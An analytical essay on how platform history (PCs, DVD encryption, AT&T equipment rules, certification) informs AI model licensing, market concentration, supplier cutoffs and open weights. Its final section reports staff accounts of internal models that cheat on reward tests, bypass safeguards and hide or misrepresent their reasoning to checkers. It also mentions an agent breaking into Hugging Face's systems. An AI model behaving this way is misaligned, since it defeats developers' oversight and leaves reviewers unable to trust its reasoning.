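IBM built its first PC in 1981, largely from other companies' parts. Intel supplied the processor and Microsoft the operating system, which Microsoft kept the right to sell to others. IBM did not license anyone to copy the whole machine. Its main protection against copying was its copyright in the BIOS, a small built-in program that connected the operating system to the hardware. Compaq's engineers wrote their own equivalent without copying IBM's code, and in 1983 the company began selling compatible computers, as many others later did.

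Apple made both the Macintosh and its operating system. It began licensing the system to a few other manufacturers in 1995, but they took sales from its own machines, and it ended the programme in 1997. By then Microsoft's Windows ran on the great majority of new personal computers. Competition among manufacturers had made compatible machines cheap and varied, but much of the profit went to Microsoft and Intel, whose products nearly every manufacturer needed. IBM sold its PC business in 2005.

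When a Macintosh crashed, its owner could at least start by calling Apple, while a Windows owner might have to deal with the computer's manufacturer, Microsoft and the maker of the graphics card, each of which could blame the others. Hardware makers often write their own drivers, the programs that let an operating system use their hardware. *Improving the Reliability of Commodity Operating Systems* (Swift, Bershad and Levy, 2003) reported that drivers accounted for 85% of recently reported failures in Windows XP. A bad driver could bring down the whole computer because drivers ran with the same privileges as the core of Windows.

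Microsoft regained some control without making the hardware. Windows XP prompted users to send Microsoft a report after each crash, and Microsoft could see from the reports whose drivers were failing. Later 64-bit versions of Windows loaded only drivers with a recognised digital signature. A licensor can therefore learn a lot about its licensees' faults if its product reports them, and can set a minimum standard for what outsiders add.

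The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 exposed a limit of that standard. Microsoft had certified CrowdStrike's driver, but CrowdStrike could replace the data files the driver read without a new certificate, and one of those files caused the crash. AI products have the same weakness, because a pharmacy, for example, could change its app's instructions after the app had passed a test.

Microsoft also said after the failure that a 2009 understanding with the European Commission prevented it from closing off the core of Windows, as Apple had done with the Mac. The understanding gave outside security companies the same access that Microsoft's own security products had. Critics replied that Microsoft could have complied by moving its own products out of the core along with everyone else's. Either way, a rule meant to protect competition had affected how much damage an outside company's mistake could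 do.

Tracing a fault is harder with AI than it was with Windows, because a Windows crash usually leaves a record of which driver was running, while a chatbot's bad answer comes with no comparable record.

### Access and control in handheld computers

The PC contest mixed two kinds of openness. Microsoft let other firms build on its operating system but kept control of it, whereas IBM lost control of the platform. Boudreau (2010), in *Open Platform Strategies and Innovation*, separated the two using data from 1990 to 2004 on 21 handheld computing systems, the pocket organisers and early mobile computers that came before smartphones. Boudreau compared how open each system's owner was to independent hardware firms with how quickly new devices appeared.

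A platform owner could grant access by letting other firms make devices for its platform, as Palm did when it licensed its operating system to Handspring and Sony. An owner could also give up some control over the platform itself. In 1998, for example, Psion put its operating system into Symbian, a company it owned jointly with phone manufacturers including Nokia and Ericsson.

Greater access sped up the development of new devices by up to five times, depending on how much access the platform owner granted and how. Giving up control as well had a further positive effect, about a tenth as large. If a closed platform got two new devices a year, a fivefold increase would add eight, and also giving up control would add less than one more.

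This distinction fits AI models well. Selling API access is like granting access to a platform, while publishing the weights, or licensing a copy that the customer can retrain, is like giving up control of it. If AI followed the pattern of handheld computers, most of the benefit to new products would come from API access, and much of the loss of control would come from handing over the weights. That would favour selling API access over keeping the model in-house or handing over the weights.

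However, Boudreau counted new devices and did not measure their safety or quality. Owners may also have opened their platforms when they expected outsiders to be interested, which would exaggerate the estimated effect of opening. The sample was small, with only 21 systems.

*Does Opening a Platform Stimulate Innovation?*, an earlier version of the research, found that integrated control had an advantage for systemic innovations, which require several parts of a system to change together. Some safety measures also require this. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, for example, required changes by Anthropic, the cloud companies and their customers. A developer that sold only through its own platform would have had fewer companies to coordinate.

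In a later study of the early mobile computing industry, *Platform Boundary Choices & Governance*, Boudreau found that most successful platform owners both opened up to outside developers and coordinated the whole system.

The analogy fails in one important way, because access to the strongest AI models is itself a risk. A company with access to Palm's operating system could make another pocket organiser, whereas a criminal with direct access to Mythos 5 could look for ways into a hospital's network, even though Anthropic kept the weights. A developer therefore can't assume that it is safe merely because it has kept control of the platform.

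### The secret keys in DVD players

DVD copy protection depended on every licensee keeping a secret. Film companies scrambled their discs with a method called the Content Scramble System (CSS). An industry body, the DVD Copy Control Association, licensed it to manufacturers and software companies. It worked roughly as follows:

1. Each licensed player contained a small set of secret player keys.
2. Each disc carried a disc key, locked separately with every player key in use.
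3. The player tried its own keys until one of them unlocked the disc key.
4. The disc key unlocked further keys, which unscrambled the film.

The association refused to license developers of players for Linux, a free operating system, because anyone can read the code of open-source software. *Cryptography in Home Entertainment* explains that Linux users could then get a player only by working out the system themselves. One user told an online forum that they were "simply trying to view what we've paid good money to view", Widescreen Review reported.

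A Norwegian group reverse-engineered a software DVD player made by a licensee called Xing and found an unencrypted key. Each key was only 40 bits long, and knowing one helped the group guess as many as 170 others. In late October 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, released DeCSS, a program that could unscramble DVDs.

The licensing body could disable Xing's key by leaving it off new discs, but the attackers had plenty of others. On 8 November, *Cryptanalysis of Contents Scrambling System* (Stevenson, 1999) described weaknesses that made player keys unnecessary. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, but one of Stevenson's methods could find a disc key after about 34 million steps, which took an ordinary computer less than 20 seconds. Changing the keys could not fix this, because the weak encryption was built into every player already sold.

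Xing's carelessness was therefore only one cause. A better design would have limited the damage from one leaked key, and someone would probably have broken such a weak system eventually. But sharing a secret widely makes a leak more likely. Suppose each licensee has a 1% chance of leaking it each year, independently of the others. With ten licensees, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%. With 100 licensees, it is about 63%. The same arithmetic applies when a developer gives copies of its weights to more customers, although careful customers would lower the risk and a flaw in software they all used would raise it.

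The Advanced Access Content System (AACS), used for later discs including Blu-ray, had keys that the licensing body could revoke. In a simplified version with eight players, each player has its own key, a key shared with one neighbour, a key shared within a group of four, and a key shared by all eight. A normal disc needs only one entry, locked with the key that all eight share.

If someone publishes the four keys from player 3, the licensing body stops using them. New discs instead carry three entries, which use player 4's own key, the key shared by players 1 and 2, and the key shared by players 5 to 8. Every player except player 3 can play these discs. Excluding one player out of about a billion by the same method takes only 30 entries.

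In 2007, attackers extracted AACS keys from a software player called WinDVD. The licensing body revoked the keys in April, and WinDVD's users had to install an update before they could play new discs. Within weeks, attackers had published a key that unlocked the new discs too.

Revocation could shut out a player whose keys had leaked without disabling other players, but it protected only discs made afterwards. It could not erase copies of films that people had already made or stop attackers from extracting the next key. The DVD still replaced VHS as the main way to buy and rent films, despite the failure of CSS.

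For AI, revocation works best when the developer hosts the model and can cancel a stolen key, though it can't take back what the thief has already learned. The comparison is weakest for stolen weights, because someone with a complete set needs nothing more from the developer, whereas a pirate needed a working key for every new disc.

### AT&T and other companies' telephones

AT&T, also called the Bell System, had a near-monopoly on the US telephone network and used it to control telephone equipment. It forbade customers to attach any device it had not supplied and could cut off service to anyone who did. AT&T argued that outside equipment could harm the network, which was plausible because telephones send electrical signals into shared lines. The ban was also profitable because customers had to rent their telephones from AT&T.

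Hush-A-Phone was a cup that fitted over a telephone's mouthpiece so that people nearby couldn't overhear. About 40,000 were in use in 1950, when the Bell System had more than 35 million telephones. The small company that made it brought a case in 1948 by complaining to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the national telephone regulator. *The Myth of Hush-A-Phone v. United States* (Tran, 2019) shows that many histories are wrong to say that AT&T sued the company.

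The FCC took until December 1955 to rule for AT&T. It accepted that the cup did not physically damage the network, but found that it made speech slightly harder to understand. An appeals court reversed the decision in 1956. The judges noted that a caller could get the same effect by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece, and that the cup affected nobody outside the conversation. They held that customers could use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental".

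The FCC then ordered AT&T to allow any device that did no harm. AT&T complied as narrowly as it could and kept its ban on devices that connected its network to other systems. The ban covered the Carterfone, which linked a telephone call to a two-way radio when a user placed the handset in its cradle. Thomas Carter's company sold about 3,500 of them between 1959 and 1966.

AT&T now made a broader argument for control, which resembles the safety case for vertical integration. It said it needed control over every part of the system because it was responsible for the whole. It argued that outside equipment would divide that responsibility, and that the makers of such equipment would resist improvements that made their products obsolete.

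In *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (Johnson, 1968), the FCC found that the Carterfone had not harmed the network and that AT&T had not shown it needed to ban harmless devices to do its job. The FCC reasoned that a telephone system, like a space probe, did not need a single company to supply every part. AT&T could still block harmful devices and set reasonable technical standards. If it improved the network, it could revise the standards, and owners of outdated equipment would have to adapt it or stop using it.

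Instead of setting such standards, AT&T let customers attach outside equipment only through a protective device that it supplied and they paid for. According to *Litton Systems Inc v. American Telephone and Telegraph Company* (Oakes, 1983), the company did this because it thought badly installed equipment could be as harmful as badly made equipment, and because it feared that setting standards for its competitors would break competition law. A National Academy of Sciences report for the FCC agreed that some equipment could cause harm. It concluded that a properly enforced certification system could also protect the network, but that a regulator should run it.

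Regulators found little evidence that outside equipment harmed the telephone network. The official who examined the Carterfone found only one trivial incident, and AT&T later conceded that it had no statistically meaningful data on harm from outside equipment. Some customers had long used competitors' equipment without the protective device, and in 1975 the FCC found that no one had shown this harmed the network. Litton, which sold business telephone systems, sued AT&T for driving it out of the market. A jury found that AT&T had opposed certification in bad faith, and in 1983 an appeals court upheld damages of more than $270 million, after the tripling that competition law requires. The appeals judges had to read the evidence in Litton's favour, so their account of AT&T's motives is not neutral.

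A company that profits from a restriction deserves suspicion, and Altman's complaint about Mythos is close to the claim that AI developers exaggerate danger as AT&T did. The biggest weakness in the comparison is that AT&T could not show that outside telephones had done harm, whereas people have already used AI agents to attack dozens of organisations and Grok to make sexual images of real women. Demanding proof of harm was also less risky in AT&T's case, because a faulty telephone could be disconnected, while proof of harm from an engineered virus would come too late to prevent it.

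### Certification as a third choice

From the late 1970s, the FCC let customers plug in outside equipment if the manufacturer had registered that type of device and shown that it met technical specifications. The programme ran to 112 pages, according to History of Computer Communications. Telephone companies and state regulators challenged it, but the Fourth Circuit upheld it in *North Carolina Utilities Commission v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977).

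Three of its features could carry over to AI. First, the telephone companies' own equipment had to meet the same specifications, so AT&T could not hold its competitors to a higher standard. For AI, that would mean testing a developer's own apps the same way as its customers' apps. Second, unregistered equipment could still connect through the telephone company's protective device, much as a customer without special approval can use Fable instead of Mythos. Third, the specifications covered only harm to the network. The FCC (2000) later explained that it left call quality to consumer-protection law and the market.

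Anthropic's vetting differs from the FCC's programme because Anthropic itself decides who qualifies. Some of the companies it vets may compete with it, a conflict of interest that also worried AT&T's own lawyers and planners. A regulator or an independent tester could reduce that conflict but would need to understand the models nearly as well as the developer does.

In 2000 the FCC decided to hand most of the programme to industry. Its *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review of Adopting Technical Criteria and Approving Terminal Equipment* concluded that this would cut costs and delays without measurably increasing the possibility of harm. The technical criteria stayed in force. The network remained safe, but the history doesn't show whether this was because certification worked or because the danger had always been small.

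Whether certification is the best choice depends on how bad the harm could be. Suppose outside firms want to connect 1,000 products, 950 harmless and 50 harmful. A test catches 80% of the harmful products but rejects 10% of the harmless ones. Each harmless product brings a benefit of 1, and each harmful one does damage of H.

| Policy | Harmless products admitted | Harmful products admitted | Net benefit |
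|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude them all | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Certify | 855 | 10 | 855 − 10H |
| Admit them all | 950 | 50 | 950 − 50H |

Leaving aside the cost of testing, admitting every product is best if H is below about 2.4, because the test would reject too many useful ones. Certification is best if H is between 2.4 and 85.5. Above that, the ten harmful products that pass the test do more damage than the 855 useful ones are worth, so exclusion is best unless the test improves. A travel agency's chatbot probably belongs in one of the two lower ranges, while unfiltered access to a model that can break into networks could belong in the highest.

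The test would be much harder to design for AI. An engineer can measure the voltage a telephone puts on a line, and other telephones of the same design will behave the same way. Nobody has an equally reliable measure of whether a model will deceive a user or help an attacker who phrases a request cleverly. AI models also keep changing. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.2 in about five months, whereas nine years passed between the Carterfone decision and the court ruling that upheld registration. If certifying a model took even one year, the model could easily be out of use by the time the certificate was issued.

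Certification also did little to stop people who set out to cheat. In the 1960s and 1970s, hobbyists and criminals built "blue boxes" to imitate the tones that AT&T's equipment used to route calls, which let them make long-distance calls for free. They would not have submitted these devices for registration. AT&T prosecuted some users, but the lasting fix was to move the routing signals to a separate channel that callers couldn't reach. A developer that certifies its customers would also need its own filters and monitoring, because an attacker can use a certified app.

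## Market concentration and its effects on safety

AT&T could dictate terms to telephone makers because nearly every American caller depended on its network. An AI developer has similar power over the firms that build on its model only if those firms can't get a comparable model elsewhere. Whether they can depends on how concentrated the market is, meaning how much a few companies dominate sales.

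Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market of thousands of tiny firms scores close to zero. The US merger guidelines of 2023 treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

Suppose four developers have 45%, 30%, 15% and 10% of the market for frontier models. Their index is

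45² + 30² + 15² + 10² = 2,025 + 900 + 225 + 100 = 3,250

The four developers license their models to twenty app makers, each with 5% of the app market. That market's Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 20 × 5², or 500, so it looks very competitive. Licensing has increased the number of companies selling products, but the supply of models is as concentrated as before. If the app makers choose models in proportion to the developers' shares, nine of the twenty depend on the same developer. A customer who leaves one of those nine apps because of a bad answer may get the same answer from another.

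| Arrangement | Index for models | Index for apps |
|---|---|---|
| Developers license to twenty equal app makers | 3,250 | 500 |
| Largest developer buys five of the app makers and keeps licensing to the rest | 3,250 | 1,000 |
| Each developer sells only its own app and keeps its share | 3,250 | 3,250 |

### How concentrated the market is

Market shares counted by seller understate concentration when one seller licenses its model to another. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) reports that at the end of 2023 OpenAI had 39% of spending on generative AI and Microsoft, whose products ran on OpenAI's models, had 30%. Counted as separate sellers, they add 39² + 30², or 2,421, to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of squared market shares, but they add 69², or 4,761, if shares are counted by whose model was used.

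More recent figures are incomplete. The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI earn 89% of the revenue of 34 leading AI startups. According to MT Newswires' *Market Chatter* (2026), their share rose by 4.5 percentage points in the six months to May. Even if the two split that revenue equally, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would be at least 3,960. But Hwang, a reporter for the Korean outlet DigitalToday, notes that the survey leaves out listed companies such as Google and Microsoft. It also mixes model developers with app makers, so the 89% isn't a share of any single market.

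Korinek and Vipra expect costs to push the market towards fewer developers, because training a model is expensive but answering one more question costs little. A developer that spends $1 billion on training and has 100 million customers must recover $10 from each. A rival that spends the same on an equally good model but has 10 million customers must recover $100 from each. The computing power to train Google's Gemini Ultra cost an estimated $130 million in 2023, and such spending had been growing about threefold a year. At that rate, a leading model would cost almost $4 billion to train in 2026. Large developers also have an advantage over specialists because one model can serve lawyers, programmers and travel agents.

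Yet the OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* found many more developers and much lower prices than two years earlier.

| Measure | Earlier | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding | 9 in January 2024 | 47 |
| Language models on offer | 22 in January 2024 | 453 |
| Developers offering the best quality available at some price | 2 about three years earlier | 8 |
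| Price of a given quality, if January 2024 is 100 | 100 | Just over 20 |

Developers usually hold a place among those eight for only a few months. This turnover is good evidence of competition for ordinary uses, such as summarising documents, but weaker evidence for the uses that matter most to safety, because few of the 453 models could replace Mythos 5 in a search for security holes. The OECD itself still calls the market highly oligopolistic, meaning that a few firms dominate it.

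The markets for inputs such as chips and cloud computing are more concentrated than the market for models. The OECD brief cites estimates that in 2023 Nvidia had 90% of the market for the chips that train and run AI, and three companies had 74% of the cloud computing market. Nvidia's share alone contributes 8,100 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for chips. The five largest US technology firms spent $400 billion on capital equipment and buildings in 2025, and forecasters expected them to spend $660 billion in 2026. Several of these firms also develop models and sell products that use them. The OECD is concerned that such a firm can favour its own model, bundle it with software that customers already need, and make it costly for them to leave. A firm could do this even while the price of models falls.

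Korinek and Vipra also worry about integration, and about tipping, in which a leader's advantages grow until nobody can catch up. But they show how quickly a lead can disappear. In September 2023 they described a market that OpenAI dominated with GPT-4. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4, and Musk's xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding.

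Barnett (2026), a legal scholar, views partnerships between cloud companies and developers more favourably, as an efficient division of work in which the cloud company supplies money and computers and the developer supplies research. Most developers also work with several cloud companies, as Anthropic does with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so no single cloud company can easily keep a competitor's model from customers.

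Fortune's *AI rivals like OpenAI, Nvidia and Oracle are collaborating to build Stargate* (2025) describes a paper by Madhavi Singh of Yale Law School, who argues that this joint data-centre project threatens to stifle competition. Barnett's point about multiple partners is a reasonable answer where the partnerships really are open to others, but a weaker one for an app maker whose supplier has started to compete with it.

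### Why a supplier might refuse to sell

Foreclosure means that a supplier denies a rival an input the rival needs, or gives it a worse version. A supplier may gain nothing by doing this. Suppose customers will pay 10 for a coding assistant, an app maker's other costs are 4, and only one developer has a suitable model. The developer can charge app makers 6 and take all the profit. If it buys one app maker and refuses to supply the others, it still makes 6.

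Barnett explains that this argument, which economists and lawyers developed from the 1950s, persuaded American courts that vertical integration is usually harmless. They kept an exception for when integration makes it harder for an equally efficient competitor to enter the market. In the example, an app maker with many customers might one day train its own model and compete for the developer's 6. If the developer refuses to supply the app maker now, the app maker has to build a model and an app at once, which is much more expensive.

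The best-known case is *United States v. Microsoft*, which an appeals court decided in 2001. Netscape's web browser threatened Windows' market position, and Microsoft responded by including its own browser with Windows at no extra charge and making deals that kept Netscape out of the main distribution channels. Netscape did not survive as an independent company. Barnett notes that customers also got a free browser, so people can still dispute whether the harm outweighed the benefit.

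AI coding tools fit this pattern fairly well. AI developers sell models to the makers of these tools, offer competing tools, and have reason to fear that a successful customer will train its own model.

### Windsurf and Cursor

Windsurf sold a coding assistant that used Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic, which was promoting its own coding product, Claude Code, cut off Windsurf's access in mid-2025 while OpenAI was negotiating to buy the company. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* reports that Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan mentioned a shortage of computing power, but also said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI." Shisa AI's *AI value chain*, a blog post from another AI company, states that no one had misused any data.

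OpenAI never bought Windsurf. Its leaders joined Google, and another coding company, Cognition, took over the rest of the business.

Later that summer, Anthropic blocked OpenAI itself from Claude, alleging a breach of contract. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Yanks OpenAI's Access to Claude Model*, OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools to compare the two companies' models, including their replies to prompts about self-harm and defamation. OpenAI said that testing competitors' models was standard practice and improved safety. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety evaluations. Without that exception, the block would have removed one of the few outside testers skilled enough to examine Claude closely.

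The dispute over Cursor, another coding tool, was larger. SpaceX, which owned the Grok models, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026, so OpenAI was now supplying a competitor. Cursor had worked with OpenAI for nearly four years, but it was already offering Grok 4.5, which it had built with SpaceX's AI division (Constantin, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, 2026).

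Two weeks after SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor with models on 12 November. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says the main reason was that OpenAI could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms, because Musk's companies had violated contracts before. It cites Twitter's conduct after Musk bought it and Musk's admission under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms on distillation. OpenAI added that its forthcoming model, Astra, made it more accountable for how customers behaved. The contract gave OpenAI only a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership.

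Within hours of OpenAI's decision to cut off Cursor, Anthropic made the opposite choice. It planned to add computing power for Claude in Cursor, according to Shah and Kalia's *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*. State of AI's *OpenAI Cut Cursor Off Over Musk* (2026) argues that Anthropic's own terms gave it broader grounds to leave, but that it had been buying computing power from SpaceX for five months. Anthropic therefore had a commercial reason to stay on good terms with SpaceX, so its choice doesn't show that OpenAI's fears were groundless.

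*OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI extended the 12 November deadline when it arrived and never carried out the cutoff. On 2 December the two companies announced that Cursor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, would offer OpenAI's GPT-6 models, including Astra, under a new agreement with stronger protections on the use of the models and their outputs.

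### Telling a safety reason from a commercial one

Kaplan's explanation for Windsurf was openly commercial. OpenAI's explanation for Cursor was harder to judge because the facts fit both a safety motive and a commercial one. If SpaceX distilled Astra, it could produce a model with dangerous abilities and weaker safeguards, and it could also produce a cheaper competitor.

| Question | Windsurf, 2025 | Cursor, 2026 |
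|---|---|---|
| What reason did the supplier give? | Limited computing power, and reluctance to sell to OpenAI | Past contract violations, and responsibility for a more powerful model |
| Is there evidence of earlier misconduct? | None reported | Yes, by other companies that Musk controlled |
| Would the supplier have been helping a competitor? | Yes, if OpenAI had completed the purchase | Yes |
| Was a narrower measure possible? | Anthropic could have waited for the sale to go through | The companies agreed on one in December |

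The December agreement suggests that OpenAI wanted protection from misuse, since it resumed supplying a competitor once it had better terms. But a company that used the threat of a cutoff to get a better deal would have done the same. OpenAI credits technical progress by both companies but has not published enough detail for outsiders to check whether the new protections would prevent distillation.

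Constantin notes that under OpenAI's original plan, programmers could still have used its models inside Cursor after the cutoff, with their own API keys and at standard prices. OpenAI would have had more control through a direct contract with each programmer. But its models' replies would still have appeared in software that SpaceX owned, which doesn't fit well with the fear of distillation.

A regulator could learn more from a developer's whole record of cutting off customers than from one dispute. For example, 100 customers might have committed similar breaches, 20 of them competitors of the developer. If the developer cut off 10 of the 20 competitors but only 8 of the other 80 customers, competitors were five times as likely to lose access. That would be strong evidence of a commercial motive, unless competitors' breaches were more dangerous in some way the comparison missed. Only the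 developer has these records, so the regulator would need the power to demand them. Developers could also publish their rules for cutting off customers before any dispute begins, which would make it harder to invent a reason afterwards.

### Keeping the best model for one's own products

A developer can also quietly foreclose its customers by selling them a weaker model than the one it uses itself. 龙's *Anthropico和OpenAI会停止向企业出售他们最先进的AI技术吗？* summarises a report that the technology news site The Information published on 17 August 2026. It asks whether Anthropic and OpenAI will stop selling their most advanced AI to other businesses, and describes three pressures on them to do so.

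A lab might restrict access to its best models for three reasons. The first is safety, as in the staged releases that the government has pressed for and Fable's limits on cybersecurity. The second is distillation, which a former Anthropic researcher told The Information was basically impossible to prevent completely. The third is profit. Some investors have warned app makers that Anthropic may reserve its best technology for its own products, which already compete with those of some customers, including the design company Canva.

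The report also claims, more specifically, that Anthropic and OpenAI don't have to weaken the models in the same way when they use them in their own products. For Anthropic this is partly true. Its public chat apps run Fable with the filters on, but Claude Security runs Mythos 5, which an independent security company can't get just by signing up for the API. Claude Security's narrow interface is a safety reason for the difference, but then an independent product with an equally narrow interface should also qualify for Mythos 5. Anthropic's motives will therefore be easier to judge from how many of the security companies it works with get Mythos 5, and on what terms, than from anything it says about them.

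Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that developers may do better selling products built on their best models than selling the models. But developers have strong reasons to keep selling the models. The API business brings Anthropic and OpenAI billions of dollars, and The Information expects that Anthropic would face a large antitrust investigation if it used its leading position to withhold its best models.

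Some customers are preparing to depend less on AI companies. Cursor and the legal AI company Harvey have begun training their own models, according to 龙's summary. *Meta and Microsoft want to stop their employees using Claude* (Hale, 2026) describes large technology companies trying to rely less on other firms' AI. Semafor reports that business customers fear the engineers AI companies send to help them will learn their trade and then compete with them.

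These efforts would make the model market less concentrated, but they would also create more developers, each of which has to do its own safety work. A legal AI company may be very good at checking citations but have nobody who can test whether its model deceives people.

### Racing, agreements and supervision

Competition can make a developer release a model before it has finished testing, and the pressure grows with the number of competitors. Suppose a developer is considering another month of tests, and each competitor has an independent 10% chance of releasing a comparable model in that time. The chance that at least one does so is 10% with one competitor and 27% with three. The OECD's leading group has eight developers, so if all of them count, each faces seven competitors and the chance is 52%.

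How hard developers race depends on how closely matched they are as well as how many there are, so two closely matched companies can race harder than ten that are far apart. Korinek and Vipra observed that OpenAI had repeatedly released an update shortly after another company took first place on a popular ranking of models, as Google did in August 2024. This is evidence that developers time their releases to beat each other, but not that OpenAI cut its safety tests to do so.

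A small group of developers can also agree more easily to slow down. Four developers form six pairs that must trust each other, and eight form 28. Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* that both companies have pledged to slow the pace of AI development, which alarmed some customers. The two companies also came close to a deal to stress-test each other's AI, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. This evidence is mildly encouraging, but a pledge by two companies leaves the others free to catch up. Competition law is also meant to prevent competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, so developers may need a government's permission to make a binding agreement.

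A concentrated market gives governments fewer companies to supervise. A team of inspectors that could examine four developers thoroughly would have to rush through 47. In June 2026, US officials controlled who could use the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic by dealing with just those two companies. DesignRush, a business news site, reports that on 26 June OpenAI offered a preview of GPT-5.6 to only about 20 government-approved companies. Anthropic's Fable 5 was still unavailable that day.

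Because the US government was holding back both models, an ordinary business that had lost Fable 5 could not switch to GPT-5.6. Altman objected, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." American officials also have no such control over Chinese developers, some of which are in the OECD's leading group. If strict supervision at home drives customers abroad, having few American developers to supervise will improve safety less than it seems.

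### Depending on the same model

In the example of the twenty app makers, say each model has a 2% chance each year of a fault serious enough to make its apps unsafe. If all twenty use the same model, there is a 2% chance each year that every app fails together. If they split among four models whose faults are independent, the chance that every app fails in the same year drops to 0.02⁴, or about one in six million, but the chance that at least one model has a serious fault rises to 1 − 0.98⁴, or almost 8%.

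An app has the same 2% chance of failing whether the market has one model or four, but apps that share a model are more likely to fail at the same time. A country whose hospitals all use one model could lose every hospital's AI system on the same day. If the hospitals were split among four models, those whose models still worked could take over some of the work.

Having more developers increases the risk of deliberate misuse, because an attacker needs only one model with a serious hole in its safeguards. The chance of finding one is 8% with four models, compared with 2% with one. But having more developers also protects society against a shared breakdown. Which effect matters more depends on whether people mainly fear losing a service or its misuse.

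Real models' faults aren't independent, so four developers provide less protection than a calculation that assumes independence would suggest. Most developers use Nvidia's chips and rent computers from the same few cloud companies. A technique that bypasses one model's safeguards often works on others.

The June recall of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is the clearest example of shared dependence so far. The damage was limited because customers still had Opus 4.8 and few could have come to rely on a three-day-old model. If companies had depended on a model for a year, a sudden recall would be much more disruptive, and officials might hesitate to order one even if the model were dangerous.

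### Pressure from customers and on governments

Customers can demand better treatment only if they can switch to another supplier. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reports that Anthropic was strict about discounts for business customers that had used up their purchased tokens, which gave OpenAI an opening to offer more flexible terms. Competitive pressure may also have helped soften Anthropic's 30-day retention rule.

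But giving customers more bargaining power doesn't always make AI safer, because their pressure helps most with faults that hurt them. In the retention dispute, customers wanted privacy, while the rule mainly protected other people from attacks. A developer without competitors could have ignored those customers and kept the rule, but it could also have ignored complaints about a model that gave bad medical advice.

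Large firms also have more reason to influence the law. Suppose weakening a safety rule would be worth 100 to the whole industry and the lobbying would cost 30. A developer with 45% of the market would gain 45, so it would pay for the campaign alone. Twenty equal firms would gain 5 each, so none would pay unless at least seven shared the cost. The OECD brief warns that dominant, integrated firms could use undue influence to shape regulation, but it presents this as a risk to competition and doesn't measure how much AI companies have influenced any law.

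Korinek and Vipra argue that if AI could eventually do any mental work that people can, the few companies that controlled it would gain political and social power far beyond an ordinary monopoly's. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that a government can still punish a leading developer severely. But Anthropic had competitors ready to take its place, and the government would have had less freedom to exclude the only company with a suitable model.

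### The argument over open weights

Smaller firms can lobby too if they act together, as the coalition behind the July 2026 letter on open weights did. The OECD brief largely supports the letter's economic argument. It finds that open models have lowered the cost of entering the market, put pressure on prices and reduced dependence on a few providers, although they can also draw customers into one company's wider product range.

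Access to a model can be unequal even when its weights are open. Korinek and Vipra note that Meta's free licence for Llama applied only to companies with fewer than 700 million monthly users, which kept competing social networks from benefiting.

Anthropic did not sign the letter. In a report on catastrophic risks the following month, which 龙 quotes, it repeated its warning that distilled models can spread dangerous abilities without safeguards. That warning applies to any distilled model, but it is most serious for those whose weights anyone can download. Supporters of open models reply that such models, including those distilled from Claude, help programmers defend themselves, and point to an incident in which an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems.

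Both sides can be right, because they are talking about different abilities. The index leaves out much of the benefit of open models, since a free model earns no revenue. If half of all use moved to free models and the four developers kept the same shares of the remaining sales, the index would still be 3,250, even though customers would depend on those developers much less. A hospital can reduce its dependence with a substitute that summarises patients' records when its usual model is unavailable, even if that substitute can't break into a network. Publishing models well below the frontier can therefore give many customers an alternative without giving attackers the most dangerous abilities, though it won't help a security company that needs something as strong as Mythos 5.

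## Keeping the strongest models inside the developer

A developer can not only withhold the weights of its strongest model but also bar everyone outside the company from using it. This is the most extreme form of vertical integration, because the developer is the model's only user. The developer still uses the model to write software, run experiments, look for security holes and help design the next model.

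Much of this already happens. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) reports an estimate from a leaked letter by the investment firm Situational Awareness that Anthropic itself accounts for roughly a third of all Claude use, up from less than 10% in the first half of 2026. This is weak evidence because it is an investor's guess. METR, a nonprofit that Anthropic has allowed to assess its models and safety practices, has studied the effects of internal use and found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

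Researchers use the term "recursive self-improvement" for using AI models to build better ones. People still direct this work, but many researchers worry about a loop in which each model builds the next and nobody fully understands the result.

### What staff told Axios

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, reported that many employees no longer believed the companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates described models that were difficult or impossible to control in tests.

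The sources gave two reasons. Developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and a more capable model finds more ways to cheat, including by bypassing safeguards. Researchers have also relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but the most advanced internal models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading version for whoever is checking.

Some staff think the problem is fixable, and others want the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal is to keep future frontier models for internal use and let outsiders benefit only through products built on them.

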